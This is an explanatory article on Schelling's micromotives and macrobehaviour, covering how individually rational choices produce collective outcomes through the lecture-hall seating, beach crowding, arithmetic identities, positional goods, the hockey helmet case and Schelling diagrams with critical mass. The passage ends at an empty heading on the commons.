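# Micromotives and macrobehaviour: why individually best choices need not add up to the best collective result

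## What are micromotives and macrobehaviour?

Micromotives and macrobehaviour are terms from the title of a 1978 book by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016). A micromotive is the aim, preference or rule on which one individual acts. Macrobehaviour is the pattern or total that many individuals' actions produce together. Schelling was interested in how one leads to the other, especially when each person makes the best choice open to them and the result is still worse, for everyone or in total, than another they could have reached.

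Schelling's first example is a lecture hall. According to SuperSummary's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, a chapter-by-chapter digest of the book, he arrived to give a talk and found 800 people packed into the rear of the hall, with the first dozen rows empty. The example raises the question of what each person was trying to do.

Schelling suggested several reasons why an audience might leave the front rows empty, most of which Ruoff and Schneider (2006) quote in *Segregation in the Classroom*. Perhaps everyone likes to sit as near the rear as possible. Perhaps everyone wants to sit behind everyone else, which is a different preference because it depends on where others sit. Perhaps people want company, or hate to be "conspicuously alone", so latecomers sit near the early arrivals, who happened to choose the back. Or perhaps most of the audience learned elsewhere that the front is a bad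 place to be, and kept the habit. *Individual behaviour and aggregate outcomes*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture notes, adds another possible reason, that the doors are at the back and people don't like walking. Any of these would leave the front rows empty, so the seating alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Schelling called what the audience is doing "purposive, contingent behavior", a phrase highlighted in Athenarium's *Contingent behavior*. Purposive means that people have aims and act on them. Schelling meant this literally. People in a burning building are trying to get out, and an observer can often predict what they will do by working through the problem as they see it. People can still be wrong about how to get what they want, or want something foolish.

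Contingent behaviour depends on what others do or are expected to do. Drivers who switch on their headlights at sundown are responding to the dark, not to each other, so the total is simply the sum of their separate responses. Someone who wants to sit as far back as possible is nearly as simple a case because, according to the Helsinki notes, they don't need to guess how many others will come. But someone following the rule "sit behind everyone else" has to watch the other people in the room, who may be watching them too.

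Ruoff and Schneider checked whether real audiences behave this way. They filmed 135 students arriving for a compulsory lecture at the University of Konstanz, and gave each student a number so that they could match arrival times to seats. Each extra metre between the door and a row cut the rate at which its seats filled by about 8%, but other people mattered more. The first ten students had sat down in three small groups, and seats right beside the most central group filled at about five times the rate of seats away from it. Yet seats with somebody immediately next to, in front of or behind them filled more slowly than seats without. The students wanted to sit near a group but leave a gap. Although this was one class in one room, the results are hard to explain if each student chose a seat as though the hall were empty.

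### Equilibrium and externality

Once everyone has sat down and nobody wants to move, the lecture hall is in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. For the hall, in Schelling's words, it means "only that nobody alone can do better by changing to any available seat". People may still dislike the arrangement, and other arrangements might also have lasted. In the extracts from the book collected under the title *Thomas C. Schelling*, he writes that the body of a hanged man is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, but "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right".

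An equilibrium can be bad for all 800 people. Suppose, as Athenarium suggests, that people want to sit as near the lecturer as they can without being in front of everybody else. If the audience starts in the front rows, the people in row one are in front of everybody, so they move to seats just behind the last occupied row. That leaves row two in front, and its occupants do the same. This continues until the audience reaches the back wall and there are no free seats behind anyone. The people at the front of the block still dislike where they are, but the only free seats are further forward, which is worse.

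If the same 800 people sat in the same order a dozen rows nearer the stage, they would all be better off, because each would be closer to the lecturer with the same neighbours and the same number of people in front. But nobody can make this happen alone, because one person who moves forward ends up sitting in front of the whole audience. Even an usher who moved the entire block would have to rope off the rear seats, or people would start drifting back.

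The drift results from an externality, an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser does not take into account. A person who moves from row one to the back benefits, but does not consider that the people in row two are worse off because they are now in front.

### What counts as a better result

The Helsinki notes give a numerical example that defines "better" exactly. People in a town can spend their free time at a park or a beach. The park never gets crowded and is worth 20, in money, to each visitor. The beach is worth 100 to someone who has it alone, 90 each to two people, 80 each to three, and so on. Suppose for simplicity that the town has nine residents.

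| People at the beach | Each of them gets | Each person in the park gets | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 260 |
| 4 | 70 | 20 | 380 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 380 |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 360 |
| 7 | 40 | 20 | 320 |
| 9 | 20 | no one there | 180 |

As long as the beach offers more than 20, somebody in the park has a reason to go. People keep moving until all nine are at the beach, each getting 20, so the town is as well off as if it had no beach. When five people are at the beach, a sixth leaves the park because the move raises their own payoff from 20 to 50. But it also lowers the payoff of the five already there from 60 to 50 each, an externality of 50 in total, so the town as a whole is 20 worse off.

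The collective optimum, in its first sense, is the pattern with the highest total payoff, or equivalently the highest average if the number of people is fixed. Here the highest total is 380. The Helsinki notes give the optimum as five bathers, but four produce the same total, because the fifth gains 40 and reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 10.

Adding up like this requires a common unit and a reason to count each unit equally, whoever receives it. Money and minutes of travelling time can usually serve as common units, but whether to count them equally is a judgement, since 20 in cash may matter much more to a poor resident than to a rich one. The pleasure of a good seat in a lecture hall has no common unit, so no one can say how many people's mild comfort outweighs one person's embarrassment in the front row.

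When payoffs cannot be summed, economists use a weaker standard named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A collective optimum is then any pattern that allows no further Pareto improvement. Moving from nine bathers to five is a Pareto improvement because five people go from 20 to 60 and the four who return to the park still have 20. Moving the whole lecture audience forward was also one, under the rule that Athenarium suggests.

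The two standards can lead to different conclusions. With seven people at the beach, each gets 40. Sending two of them to the park would raise the total from 320 to 380, but those two would lose 20 each, so it is not a Pareto improvement. No other arrangement is one either, because keeping all seven at 40 or better means leaving exactly those seven where they are. Seven bathers is therefore Pareto optimal but well short of the highest total. Payments can resolve the conflict. If the five who stay each pay 10 to the two who leave, split equally, the two end up with 45 each and the five with 50, so all seven are better off. This is one reason economists are much more comfortable adding up money when the gainers can compensate the losers.

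### Not intended, not liked, not the best available

People who write about Schelling's examples often run together claims that need separate evidence. One is that nobody intended the pattern. *Convention, Social Order, and the Two Coordinations* (Klein, 1997) treats the idea that a visible pattern can emerge without a designer as a central theme of Schelling's 1978 book. This is true of a huge range of patterns, many of them harmless or good. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) gives the example of a short man who marries a tall woman and changes the distribution of genes in the population without meaning to. The 1978 book describes an ant colony, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Readings* (2008). No ant knows whether too many or too few others are out looking for food, yet the colony works well. Markets are the best-known human case, and Schelling thought they coordinated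 people remarkably well.

Another claim is that people dislike the pattern. Klein lists this as a theme too, but says only that the people who generate a pattern sometimes find it unsatisfactory. Whether they do is a question of fact, and the lecture hall is a weak case. In Konstanz nobody sat in the first row and one student sat in the second, as Schelling would have expected, yet 94% were satisfied with their seats. Kearns (2018), in *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, reports a 2009 survey of a university class in which 59% were happy with where they sat and 10% were unhappy. Both results measure students' satisfaction with their own seats, given where everyone else sat, which is close to measuring whether the room was in equilibrium. A student could be satisfied with their own seat and still prefer that the whole class sat six rows nearer the board.

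People's dislike of a collective result also does not prove that another result would be better for everyone. Suppose everyone in an audience wants to sit as near the rear as possible. The people in the middle rows are disappointed, but somebody has to sit there, and moving one of them back means moving someone else forward.

The remaining claim is that the same people, with the same seats or the same beach, could have produced a better pattern, either one with a higher total or a Pareto improvement. Only then has the group failed to reach the collective optimum. This can happen even when nobody complains. In his 1971 paper, Schelling mentions typewriter keyboards and the pitches of screws, which persist despite their inefficiency until someone makes a heroic effort to change them all at once, yet most typists have never wished for another keyboard. It can also happen when people openly dislike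 the result, as with the Christmas cards they send because they expect to receive them. Kearns sums this up by saying that everybody hates the custom and no individual can break the cycle.

The same paper warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that some "unseen hand" must have produced whatever people collectively wanted. Depressions result from the separate decisions of millions of savers, though nobody wants a lower income. Schelling wrote that people acting individually often "can only affect their own positions within the overall results".

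### Where the terms come from

In 1776 Adam Smith described an individual who promotes "an end which was no part of his intention". He thought this process served the public in many cases but not in all, as Boston University's *Economic Behavior and Rationality* (2019) stresses. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published a paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action.

Schelling came to the subject from studying bargaining and war. He spent five years in the American foreign aid bureaus, working largely on negotiations, and made his name with *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In May 1969 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly on defence, published his memorandum *Models of Segregation* (1969). It modelled how individual preferences about neighbours could separate two groups of people, and introduced his most famous model, the checkerboard model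 of neighbourhoods. The 1971 paper developed the same models in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Hegselmann (2017) calls it the most cited article that journal has published.

The word "micromotives" reached a wider public the same year, through the essay "The Ecology of Micromotives" in the magazine *The Public Interest*. Steins (2005) prefers the essay to the book and describes it as a series of allegories about self-serving behaviour that leads to results nobody prefers. A 1973 paper examined either-or choices whose payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. It began with a hockey player who had suffered a severe head injury. Schelling later told Steelman, in the interview *Thomas Schelling*, that he liked to put something interesting in the first paragraph, and that helmets were a good example of something everyone might wish to be compelled to do.

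The 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* grew out of the Fels Lectures on public policy at the University of Pennsylvania and includes most of this material. After the lecture hall example, it covers results that hold by arithmetic whatever anyone does, then reusable models (thermostats, used cars, activities that need a minimum number of participants), then how people sort themselves by race, sex, age and income, which takes two chapters. The next chapter is about parents who can choose their children's genes, and the last comes from the 1973 paper. Schelling admitted in the preface that he had not written it as a single book, but said the pieces "seemed to fit together". Voronov (2006) disagreed in *Tome Raider*, a review in the Harvard student newspaper.

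Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann, for work on conflict and cooperation through game theory. The citation credited *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* with an early analysis of "tipping", the process in which some people's departures cause others to leave. W. W. Norton's 2006 edition added a preface and Schelling's Nobel lecture, on why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

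## Which results are fixed by arithmetic, whatever people choose?

Individual efforts can fail to add up because the total people are trying to change is fixed. Schelling gave the second chapter of his 1978 book to cases like this and named it after musical chairs. When ten players circle nine chairs and the music stops, one player is out. A fast player is less likely to be that one. But if all ten train for a month and double their speed, one of them will still be out, because there are still nine chairs.

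Athenarium describes another version of musical chairs that Schelling considered, in which a new player replaces each one who goes out. With ten players and nine chairs, 1,000 rounds involve 10,000 turns and eliminate 1,000 players, so players last ten rounds on average. A quick player may last thirty, but then others must last fewer than ten. Schelling called the average "mathematically predetermined".

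### Totals that have to match

If people in a telephone network can ring only each other, the number of calls made equals the number received, however often they ring. Schelling described such propositions as "true in the aggregate but not in detail". One person can make fifty calls and receive two, and most people can even receive more calls than they make. If one member of an office of ten rings each of the other nine, and nobody rings back, nine of the ten have received more calls than they made. But the average number of calls made must equal the average number received, which here is 0.9. Similarly, one family can come out ahead at Christmas by buying cheap presents, but all families together cannot receive more than they give.

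Most drivers say they are better than average, and they could be right. If nine drivers have never crashed and a tenth has crashed ten times, the average is one crash each, and nine of the ten have done better than that. Schelling pointed out that drivers may also be judging themselves by different standards, or may be deluded. According to Athenarium, the research favours delusion. But no more than half of drivers can be better than the median driver, the one in the middle. *Accounting*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides on Schelling's chapter, makes the same point about students who were all top of their school classes, half of whom find themselves in the bottom half at university.

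The slides also give Schelling's puzzle about gin and vermouth. One glass holds 100 ml of gin and another holds 100 ml of vermouth. Somebody moves a 10 ml spoonful of gin into the vermouth, stirs, and moves 10 ml of the mixture back. Is there now more vermouth in the gin, or more gin in the vermouth? The amounts are equal, even though the first spoonful was pure gin and the second was a mixture. The second spoonful contains 9.09 ml of vermouth and 0.91 ml of gin, so the gin glass ends up with 9.09 ml of vermouth, and the vermouth glass is left with 10 − 0.91 = 9.09 ml of gin.

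Suppose someone moves a 10 ml spoonful from a 100 ml glass of gin to a 100 ml glass of vermouth, then moves a 10 ml spoonful of the mixture back. However well the mixture is stirred, the first glass will end up with as much vermouth as the second has gin. If the second spoonful contained 7 ml of gin and 3 ml of vermouth, for example, each glass would end up with 3 ml of the other drink. Both glasses finish with 100 ml, so any gin missing from the first must be in the second, and an equal amount of vermouth must have replaced it. The same is true of people. If one school has 500 white pupils and another has 500 black pupils, and pupils move between them in any way that leaves 500 in each, the number of black pupils in the first school will always equal the number of white pupils in the second.

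SuperSummary's digest of the chapter includes a similar constraint on marriage. Suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,050 women, and each marriage joins one man and one woman. With 700 marriages, 300 men and 350 women are single. With 900, 100 men and 150 women are single. However many couples marry, there are 50 more single women than single men. That gap can change only if the numbers of men and women change, and these depend on things like how long each sex lives and the ages at which they marry.

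### Money that cannot leave

In a graduation speech at Berkeley, published as "What Do Economists Know?", Schelling (1995) tried to list true, important and non-obvious things that economists know. All his candidates were accounting identities, statements that two totals must be equal because of how people define them. He had recently heard intelligent-sounding people on the radio discussing a fall of almost 10% in share prices and asking where all the money was going. Apart from taxes and brokers' fees, no money was leaving the stock market, because every dollar a seller took out had been put in by a buyer.

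The money paid for shares always equals the money received for them, but this identity doesn't fix the total value of the shares. If many shareholders try to sell at once, they can push the price down by 10% and leave all shareholders poorer on paper, even though payments still equal receipts. People's choices can therefore have a collective effect even when an identity holds.

Saving was another of Schelling's examples. Somebody who skips a $10 haircut has $10 more, but the barber has $10 less. If the barber then spends less, the loss passes to someone else. Schelling concluded that private citizens as a whole cannot save more unless somebody buys the goods they stop consuming, as investment, exports or government purchases. Thrift could still raise total saving if it left banks with more to lend and companies borrowed the money to build factories. Whether companies would do so depends on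 their behaviour, which the arithmetic does not determine.

Some economists disparaged such statements as "mere identities" because no observation could prove them false. Schelling judged them by whether they told people something important that they didn't know, and didn't care whether they counted as science. He compared them to conservation laws in physics. If someone launched a squash court into orbit, hitting the ball inside would not change the momentum of the whole.

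### Queues for the ski lift

According to Athenarium's account of Schelling, speeding up a ski lift may only make the queue longer. Suppose 600 people are skiing and the lift picks up 20 of them a minute. The ride up takes ten minutes and the run down takes five, so there are 200 people on the lift and 100 on the slope. The other 300 are in the queue, which takes 15 minutes. If the resort doubles the speed of the lift but still loads 20 people a minute, the ride takes five minutes and the lift holds only 100 people. There are still 100 on the slope, so 400 are in the queue and the wait is 20 minutes.

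In both cases the lift delivers 1,200 people an hour to the top, which is two runs each. Someone who skis down faster or pushes through the queue can get a third run, but only by taking another skier's place. If they all ski faster, they spend the time they save standing in line. To give everybody more runs, the resort would have to load more people per minute.

### Who can be in the majority

In his 1971 paper on segregation, Schelling applied this kind of reasoning to how two groups can mix. He said that logical constraints "contain no news unless one just never thought of them before". The simplest is that two groups cannot both be the majority in the same place. If black and white residents each insist on being the majority where they live, only complete segregation satisfies everyone, even if none of them wants it.

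Milder demands can also conflict. Suppose white residents want to be at least three-fourths of a street and black residents want to be at least one-third. A street of 60 homes would then need 45 white households and 20 black ones, 65 in total. If white residents want at least two-thirds and black residents at least one-fifth, the demands are compatible, but only if the street has between 40 and 48 white households. Even then, there may not be enough white households in the town for everybody to live on such a street. Suppose there are 600 households of each colour. Every mixed street needs at least two white households for each black one, so the mixed streets can take at most 300 black households. At least 300 others have to live without white neighbours.

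These limits hold only if everyone counts the same area. When men and women sit alternately round a dinner table, each person has someone of the opposite sex on either side and is outnumbered two to one. But anyone who also counts the next person along on each side is in a majority of three to two. So the same seating can put everyone in a local minority or everyone in a local majority, depending on how many neighbours they count.

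Small numbers also limit how evenly groups can mix. If black patients occupy one-sixth of a hospital's beds and there are four beds to a room, at least 40% of white patients will be in all-white rooms, whether or not anyone wants or arranges this. For example, a hospital with 24 beds in six rooms would have four black patients and 20 white patients. Even if the black patients are all in different rooms, the other two rooms are all white and hold eight of the 20 white patients.

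Arithmetic also constrains how a group's makeup can change over time. If a college with no black students wants to be 10% black within a year, all of those students must be freshmen, who make up a quarter of the college. So 40% of freshmen must be black, and the college then cannot admit any more black students for three years without going over 10%.

Another result in the 1971 paper is that members of two equal-sized groups must have the same average number of neighbours from the other group, even if one group wants separation much more than the other does. Whenever a white person has a black neighbour, that black person has a white neighbour, so each mixed pair adds one to both groups' totals.

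In one of Schelling's simulations of residents who move when they dislike their surroundings, arithmetic limited how far the results for two groups could differ. The 72 "stars" demanded nearly twice as many neighbours like themselves as the 77 "zeros" did, but they ended up with 2.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with 2.0 for the zeros. This difference came from crowding. Stars had 5.35 neighbours on average and zeros had 4.55, but both groups averaged about 1.5 unlike neighbours. The stars could only become more separated by packing in more of their own kind. If the board had had no empty squares and equal numbers of each group, the ratios would have been identical.

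If one group is larger, its members have fewer neighbours from the other group on average, and the two groups' averages differ by exactly the ratio of their sizes. If 80 people are in one group, 20 are in the other, and there are 120 mixed pairs of neighbours, members of the minority average six neighbours from the other group and members of the majority average 1.5. With these group sizes, the majority's average is always a quarter of the minority's, whichever group is keener on mixing.

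### Rank and position

There is only one first place, and only ten people can be in the top ten. A group whose members all refuse to be near the bottom will keep shrinking. If nobody in a club of 100 will accept being in the lowest tenth, ten people leave. Nine of the remaining 90 are then in the lowest tenth, so they leave too, and this continues until only a few people remain.

The British economist Fred Hirsch thought such limits were becoming more important as countries grew richer. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, he argued that no amount of economic growth could satisfy people's desire for social distinction or leadership positions. He called the things they competed for positional goods but never defined the term clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs its meaning as "scarce goods that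 are fixed or near-fixed in supply". Examples include paintings by Old Masters, land by the sea, and top jobs.

The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), an article on the book, illustrates the argument with a man at a circus who stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is doing it. If they have all risen by the same amount, their feet hurt and each has the same heads in the way as before.

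The spectators' loss can be calculated exactly. Suppose a spectator's view is worth 10 when everybody sits or everybody stands, 15 to someone who stands while the others sit, and 4 to someone who sits while the others stand. The effort of standing subtracts 2.

| | Everyone else sits | Everyone else stands |
|---|---|---|
| A spectator who sits gets | 10 | 4 |
| A spectator who stands gets | 13 | 8 |

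Each spectator does better by standing, whatever the others do, so they all stand and each gets 8 instead of the 10 they would get if everyone sat. This is a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by making one choice, but everyone would be better off if they all made the other. The views are the same as when everyone sat, so the whole loss comes from having to stand. It is 2 each, or 400 for a crowd of 200. In a real crowd, some people would see better than before and others, such as children, would see worse.

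Hirsch found the same waste in the competition for jobs. As more people pursue the same leadership posts, employers ask for longer education, and applicants have to spend more to get jobs that used to require a lower qualification. Suppose ten people apply for three posts and each spends $40,000 on an extra degree. If their ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the posts and the ten have spent $400,000 in total. That money is entirely wasted only if the degree teaches them nothing useful and they don't enjoy it.

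An auction wastes less, because the buyer's money goes to the seller. When ten families bid for the only house on the seafront, a high price makes the seller richer by as much as it makes the buyer poorer. If the families work extra hours to bid more, their work still produces something for whoever pays for it, so the loss is only the amount by which they valued their free time above their pay.

The American economist Robert Frank uses "positional good" differently from Hirsch, for something whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, such as a suit for an interview. Tyssedal notes that both ideas apply to the top places in any ranking, whose number Frank says is "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". In other cases, one can apply without the other. Access to the sea is scarce even if nobody cares what their neighbours have, so Hirsch's kind of competition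 doesn't require envy or snobbery. Manufacturers can make as many good suits as people want, but each suit will still look worse when everyone else's improves.

Several critics thought Hirsch had applied the arithmetic too widely. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepted that Fortune 500 companies can have only 500 chief executives, but pointed out that the number of companies isn't fixed and that many employers are constantly looking for skilled people. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected what he took to be Hirsch's central claim, that growth is nothing more than rising prices for scarce positional goods. Tyssedal reads Hirsch as making a weaker claim, since Hirsch accepted that growth had met many people's basic needs. Lee's objection is more damaging because it concerns how many goods are fixed in number, which has to be settled case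 by case.

Things can get better even when their ranking is fixed. Econlib's *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* suggests that the average American house may now be in a better community than most of the prosperous neighbourhoods of a century ago, although the number of top locations has not grown.

### What an agreement can change

One way to tell an arithmetic limit from a problem of incentives is to ask whether somebody who could tell everyone what to do could improve the result. In the beach example, that person could send four of the nine bathers to the park and make five people better off and nobody worse off. With ten players and nine chairs, no instruction would seat everyone. Kearns showed his students a similar limit in their own lecture room. Their wishes about seats were mild, and a class of another size could have satisfied them all, but some were "collectively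 impossible" for their class. They could not all sit in the back third and also have people behind them.

Schelling made the same distinction in his Berkeley speech. After listing his identities, he complained about the saying that there is no free lunch. He preferred to say that "there are free lunches all over just waiting to be discovered or created", meaning Pareto improvements. People can achieve these by changing the rules, but no rule can make the number of calls received exceed the number made.

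The spectators face both kinds of problem. If they agree to sit, and keep to it, each gets 10 instead of 8. They cannot all get the 13 that tempted each of them to stand, because that depends on the others sitting. An agreement can hurt someone when effort changes the ranking. If the fourth-best of the ten job applicants could have overtaken the third by studying longer, a ban on extra degrees would save everyone $40,000 but keep that applicant from getting the job.

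A sloping theatre floor gives the whole audience a clearer view of the stage without anybody standing up. That solves the problem for people who only want to see the play, but not for anyone who wants a better view than everyone else.

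## When do individually best choices fail to add up?

In 1969, professional ice hockey players were in much the same position as spectators who stand up because everyone around them is standing. After a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head that year and injured his brain, *Newsweek* reported on why players did not wear helmets. Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with the magazine's explanations. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One said it was "foolish not to wear a helmet", but he went without "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced them all to wear one. Another Bruin, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarked that people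 who watched the team on television knew he didn't wear one.

The league took another ten years to act. By then, eleven years had passed since another player, Bill Masterton, died of a head injury on the ice, as Gray notes in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*. Meanwhile, manufacturers made helmets more comfortable, better ventilated and easier to see out of, according to Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet*. By the 1978–79 season, 70% of players in the National Hockey League wore one, according to a statement by the league and the players' union quoted in Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020).

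On 8 August 1979 the league made helmets compulsory for players who signed their first professional contract after 1 June that year. Players with earlier contracts could go without if they signed a waiver. The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts* reports that ten years later no more than ten players still played bareheaded. Craig MacTavish was the only one left for the two seasons before he retired in 1997, according to theScore's *Craig MacTavish retires, helmets now officially mandatory* (2014).

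People often simplify this story. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that players left to themselves "invariably skate without helmets", yet almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. "Invariably" can't be right if 70% of players wore helmets before the league required them. But the simplified story, in which each player does better without a helmet whatever the others do, is the easiest to analyse.

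### Two payoff curves

Schelling looked at either-or choices, which he labelled Left and Right. Here Left means playing bareheaded and Right means wearing a helmet. He assumed that everyone has the same payoffs, which depend only on how many others choose Right, not on who they are.

The Schelling diagram graphs these payoffs. The horizontal axis shows the share of people choosing Right. One curve shows what a person gets by choosing Left at each share, and the other shows what a person gets by choosing Right. We can predict a person's choice by checking which curve is higher at the current share.

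In a many-person prisoner's dilemma, the Left curve is higher than the Right curve everywhere, so Left is the dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever others do. Both curves rise to the right because each person who chooses Right makes everyone else better off. The right-hand end of the Right curve is higher than the left-hand end of the Left curve, so everyone would prefer all choosing Right to all choosing Left.

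A third curve shows the average payoff. It starts on the Left curve, when everyone chooses Left, and ends on the Right curve, when everyone chooses Right. In between, the average is weighted by the share of people making each choice, so when a third choose Right, it lies a third of the way from the Left curve to the Right curve.

Schelling also used k for the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else does. On the graph, k is where the Right curve crosses a horizontal line drawn from the left-hand end of the Left curve. The height of that line is what everyone gets when nobody cooperates.

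Suppose a lighthouse costs $10,000 and is worth $500 to each shipowner who uses the harbour. Then k is 20, because 20 owners can split the cost and break even, however many others use the light without paying. The success of a whaling agreement depends instead on how many ships stay out of it, because if enough of them hunt without limit, the whales will disappear however many crews restrain themselves.

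### A worked example

Two formulas reproduce one of the examples in Schelling's paper. The payoff is 8x for choosing Left and 4x − 1 for choosing Right, where x is the share of a large population choosing Right.

| Share choosing Right | Left pays | Right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7/8 | 7 | 2.5 | 3.06 |
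| All | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Left always gives a higher payoff, so everyone chooses it and gets 0. If everyone chose Right, each would get 3, but anyone who then switched to Left would get 8, so an agreement to choose Right would not hold by itself. The gain from switching to Left is 8x − (4x − 1) = 4x + 1, which rises from 1 when nobody cooperates to 5 when everybody does. With the lighthouse, the gain from leaving falls as more owners pay, because each owner's share of the bill gets smaller.

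The payoff for choosing Right is 0 when x is one quarter, so k is a quarter of the population. Any larger group gains by choosing Right, though everyone outside it gains more.

The average payoff is x(4x − 1) + (1 − x)8x = 7x − 4x². It peaks at about 3.06 when x is seven-eighths, slightly above the average of 3 when everyone cooperates by choosing Right. Someone who switches from Left to Right loses 4x + 1. The switch also raises everyone else's payoffs by a total of 8(1 − x) + 4x = 8 − 4x, because payoffs rise with x at a rate of 8 for Left-choosers and 4 for Right-choosers. Until x reaches seven-eighths, the others gain more than the switcher loses. Beyond that point they gain less, and when the last person switches, the others gain 4 while the switcher loses 5.

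### Who loses at the best average

When seven-eighths of people choose Right, they get 2.5 each and the remaining eighth get 7. Everyone is better off than with no cooperation, but the seven-eighths would get 3 each if the free riders cooperated too. Moving from full cooperation to this split, which has the highest average payoff, would therefore make seven-eighths of people worse off unless everyone shares the gain.

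One way to share it is compensation. If each person choosing Left hands over about 3.94, and the people choosing Right split the money, everyone ends up with 3.06. Another way is to take turns, so that over eight rounds each person chooses Right seven times and Left once, which also averages 3.06. A lottery that gives everyone a one-in-eight chance of choosing Left gives the same average, but some people will be unlucky.

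Schelling thought hunting and vaccination could have this form. If a limit of one deer per hunter each year is too strict, the herd grows too large, and having rangers shoot the surplus would be silly. Allowing each hunter four deer every three years might solve the problem. Vaccination is harder to divide this way. Schelling imagined the US Public Health Service announcing that, given the hazards of the smallpox vaccine, it was best to vaccinate two-thirds of the population, and that once that many were vaccinated, it was safer not to be vaccinated. He asked readers what they would choose for their children.

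The people who cooperate can even be worse off than if nobody had. If the payoff for Right is only 1.25x − 1 and the payoff for Left is still 8x, the average is highest, at about 1.8, when 52% choose Right. Those people then get −0.35 each, while the rest get 4.1. Without compensation, cooperators gain only if more than 80% of people choose Right, and the average is then below 1.8.

Organisations that choose on behalf of their members can solve part of the problem. In the original example, suppose everyone belongs to one of two equal-sized organisations. If both choose Right, all members get 3. If only one does, its members get 1 and the others get 4. If neither does, everyone gets 0. So each organisation prefers the opposite of what the other chooses. If they can also split their members between the two choices, each does best by having half its members choose Right, provided the other does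 the same. Members then get 2.5 on average, much better than 0 but still worse than 3.

A cooperating group can also be too large to attract others. If half the population commits to Right, everyone else gets 4 by choosing Left but would get only 3 if they all chose Right too, so they have no reason to form a group of their own. The rest would gain by joining together only if fewer than three-eighths of the population had already committed.

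### When some people cooperate anyway

Now suppose the payoff from Right is two higher than before, at 4x + 1. The two choices have equal payoffs when x is a quarter. If fewer than a quarter of people choose Right, others switch to it, and if more than a quarter do, some switch to Left. This mixture is therefore a stable equilibrium, in which everyone gets 2. If everyone chose Right, they would each get 5. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because neither choice is dominant, but the loss is as large as in the original example.

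Schelling's example was the tow cable. Towing takes only one cable, so a driver who breaks down without one can still be towed if the car that stops has one. Suppose a cable costs $10, each driver expects to break down once, and being stranded with no cable in either car costs $40. A driver with a cable always pays $10. When three-quarters of drivers carry cables, a driver without one has a one-in-four chance of losing $40, which also costs $10 on average. So three-quarters is the equilibrium, and everyone's expected cost is $10. The lowest average cost is about $9.38, when seven-eighths of drivers carry cables, so the equilibrium is inefficient, but not by much.

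### Two equilibria and critical mass

If the Right curve is steeper than the Left curve, choosing Right becomes more attractive as others do it. Suppose Left pays 4x and Right pays 8x − 3, where x is the share of people choosing Right. Everyone choosing Left, which pays each person 0, and everyone choosing Right, which pays each person 5, are both equilibria, because nobody gains by switching alone. The curves cross at three-quarters, which is the critical mass. Above it, choosing Right sustains itself, and below it, the practice dies out.

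In this example, k is smaller than the critical mass. Once x passes three-eighths, choosing Right gives more than 0, the payoff when nobody chooses it. Half the population can therefore gain by choosing Right together, getting 1 each. But everyone else gets 2, so each member would do better by leaving. If the group grows past the critical mass of three-quarters, nobody wants to leave and everyone outside wants to join.

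The size of the population can decide which kind of problem it has. Suppose these payoffs depend on the number of people choosing Right, and Right pays 8 − 3 = 5 when all 100 people in a town choose it. In a village of 60 with the same formulas, everyone would get 1.8 if all chose Right and 0 if nobody did, but anyone who switched to Left would get 2.4. The village has a many-person prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the 75 people needed to sustain the choice of Right. Schelling described the prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium" for this reason. In a hamlet of 30, people would be worse off if everyone chose Right than if nobody did.

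Schelling's 1978 book uses a dying seminar to introduce critical mass. About 25 people agree to meet regularly to discuss a shared interest. Most attend the first meeting, but attendance is down to about half by the third or fourth. Soon only a handful are left, and they agree to stop. Many members would have kept coming if enough others had. The decline is gradual because members differ in how many others must attend for them to keep coming. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits the book with one of the best-known early treatments of critical mass as a general model of social behaviour.

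Committee meetings can have a third pattern. Going is worth giving up the afternoon only if there will be a quorum but not so many people that you aren't needed. In one equilibrium nobody goes, and in the other some people go and others stay at home.

The payoff curves for daylight saving time are U-shaped. Things go well if everybody changes their clocks, and fairly well if nobody does. The worst case is when half do, because nobody knows when shops will open or dinner will start. Schelling said he would rather be the only person on daylight saving time than have half the world join him without knowing which half.

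Whether people can see each other's choices also matters. Someone may want to carry a gun if most others do, but not if few do. If weapons are concealed, people don't know how many others are armed, so they can keep carrying guns out of fear even after most others have stopped. Schelling suggested that reliable weapons checks might help even where a ban was impossible.

When there are two equilibria and everyone prefers the same one, changing some people's choices can tip the rest from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Heal and Kunreuther proved this in *Social Reinforcement* and characterised the smallest group that can do it. In the example with identical people, that group is just over three-quarters of the population.

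### The commons

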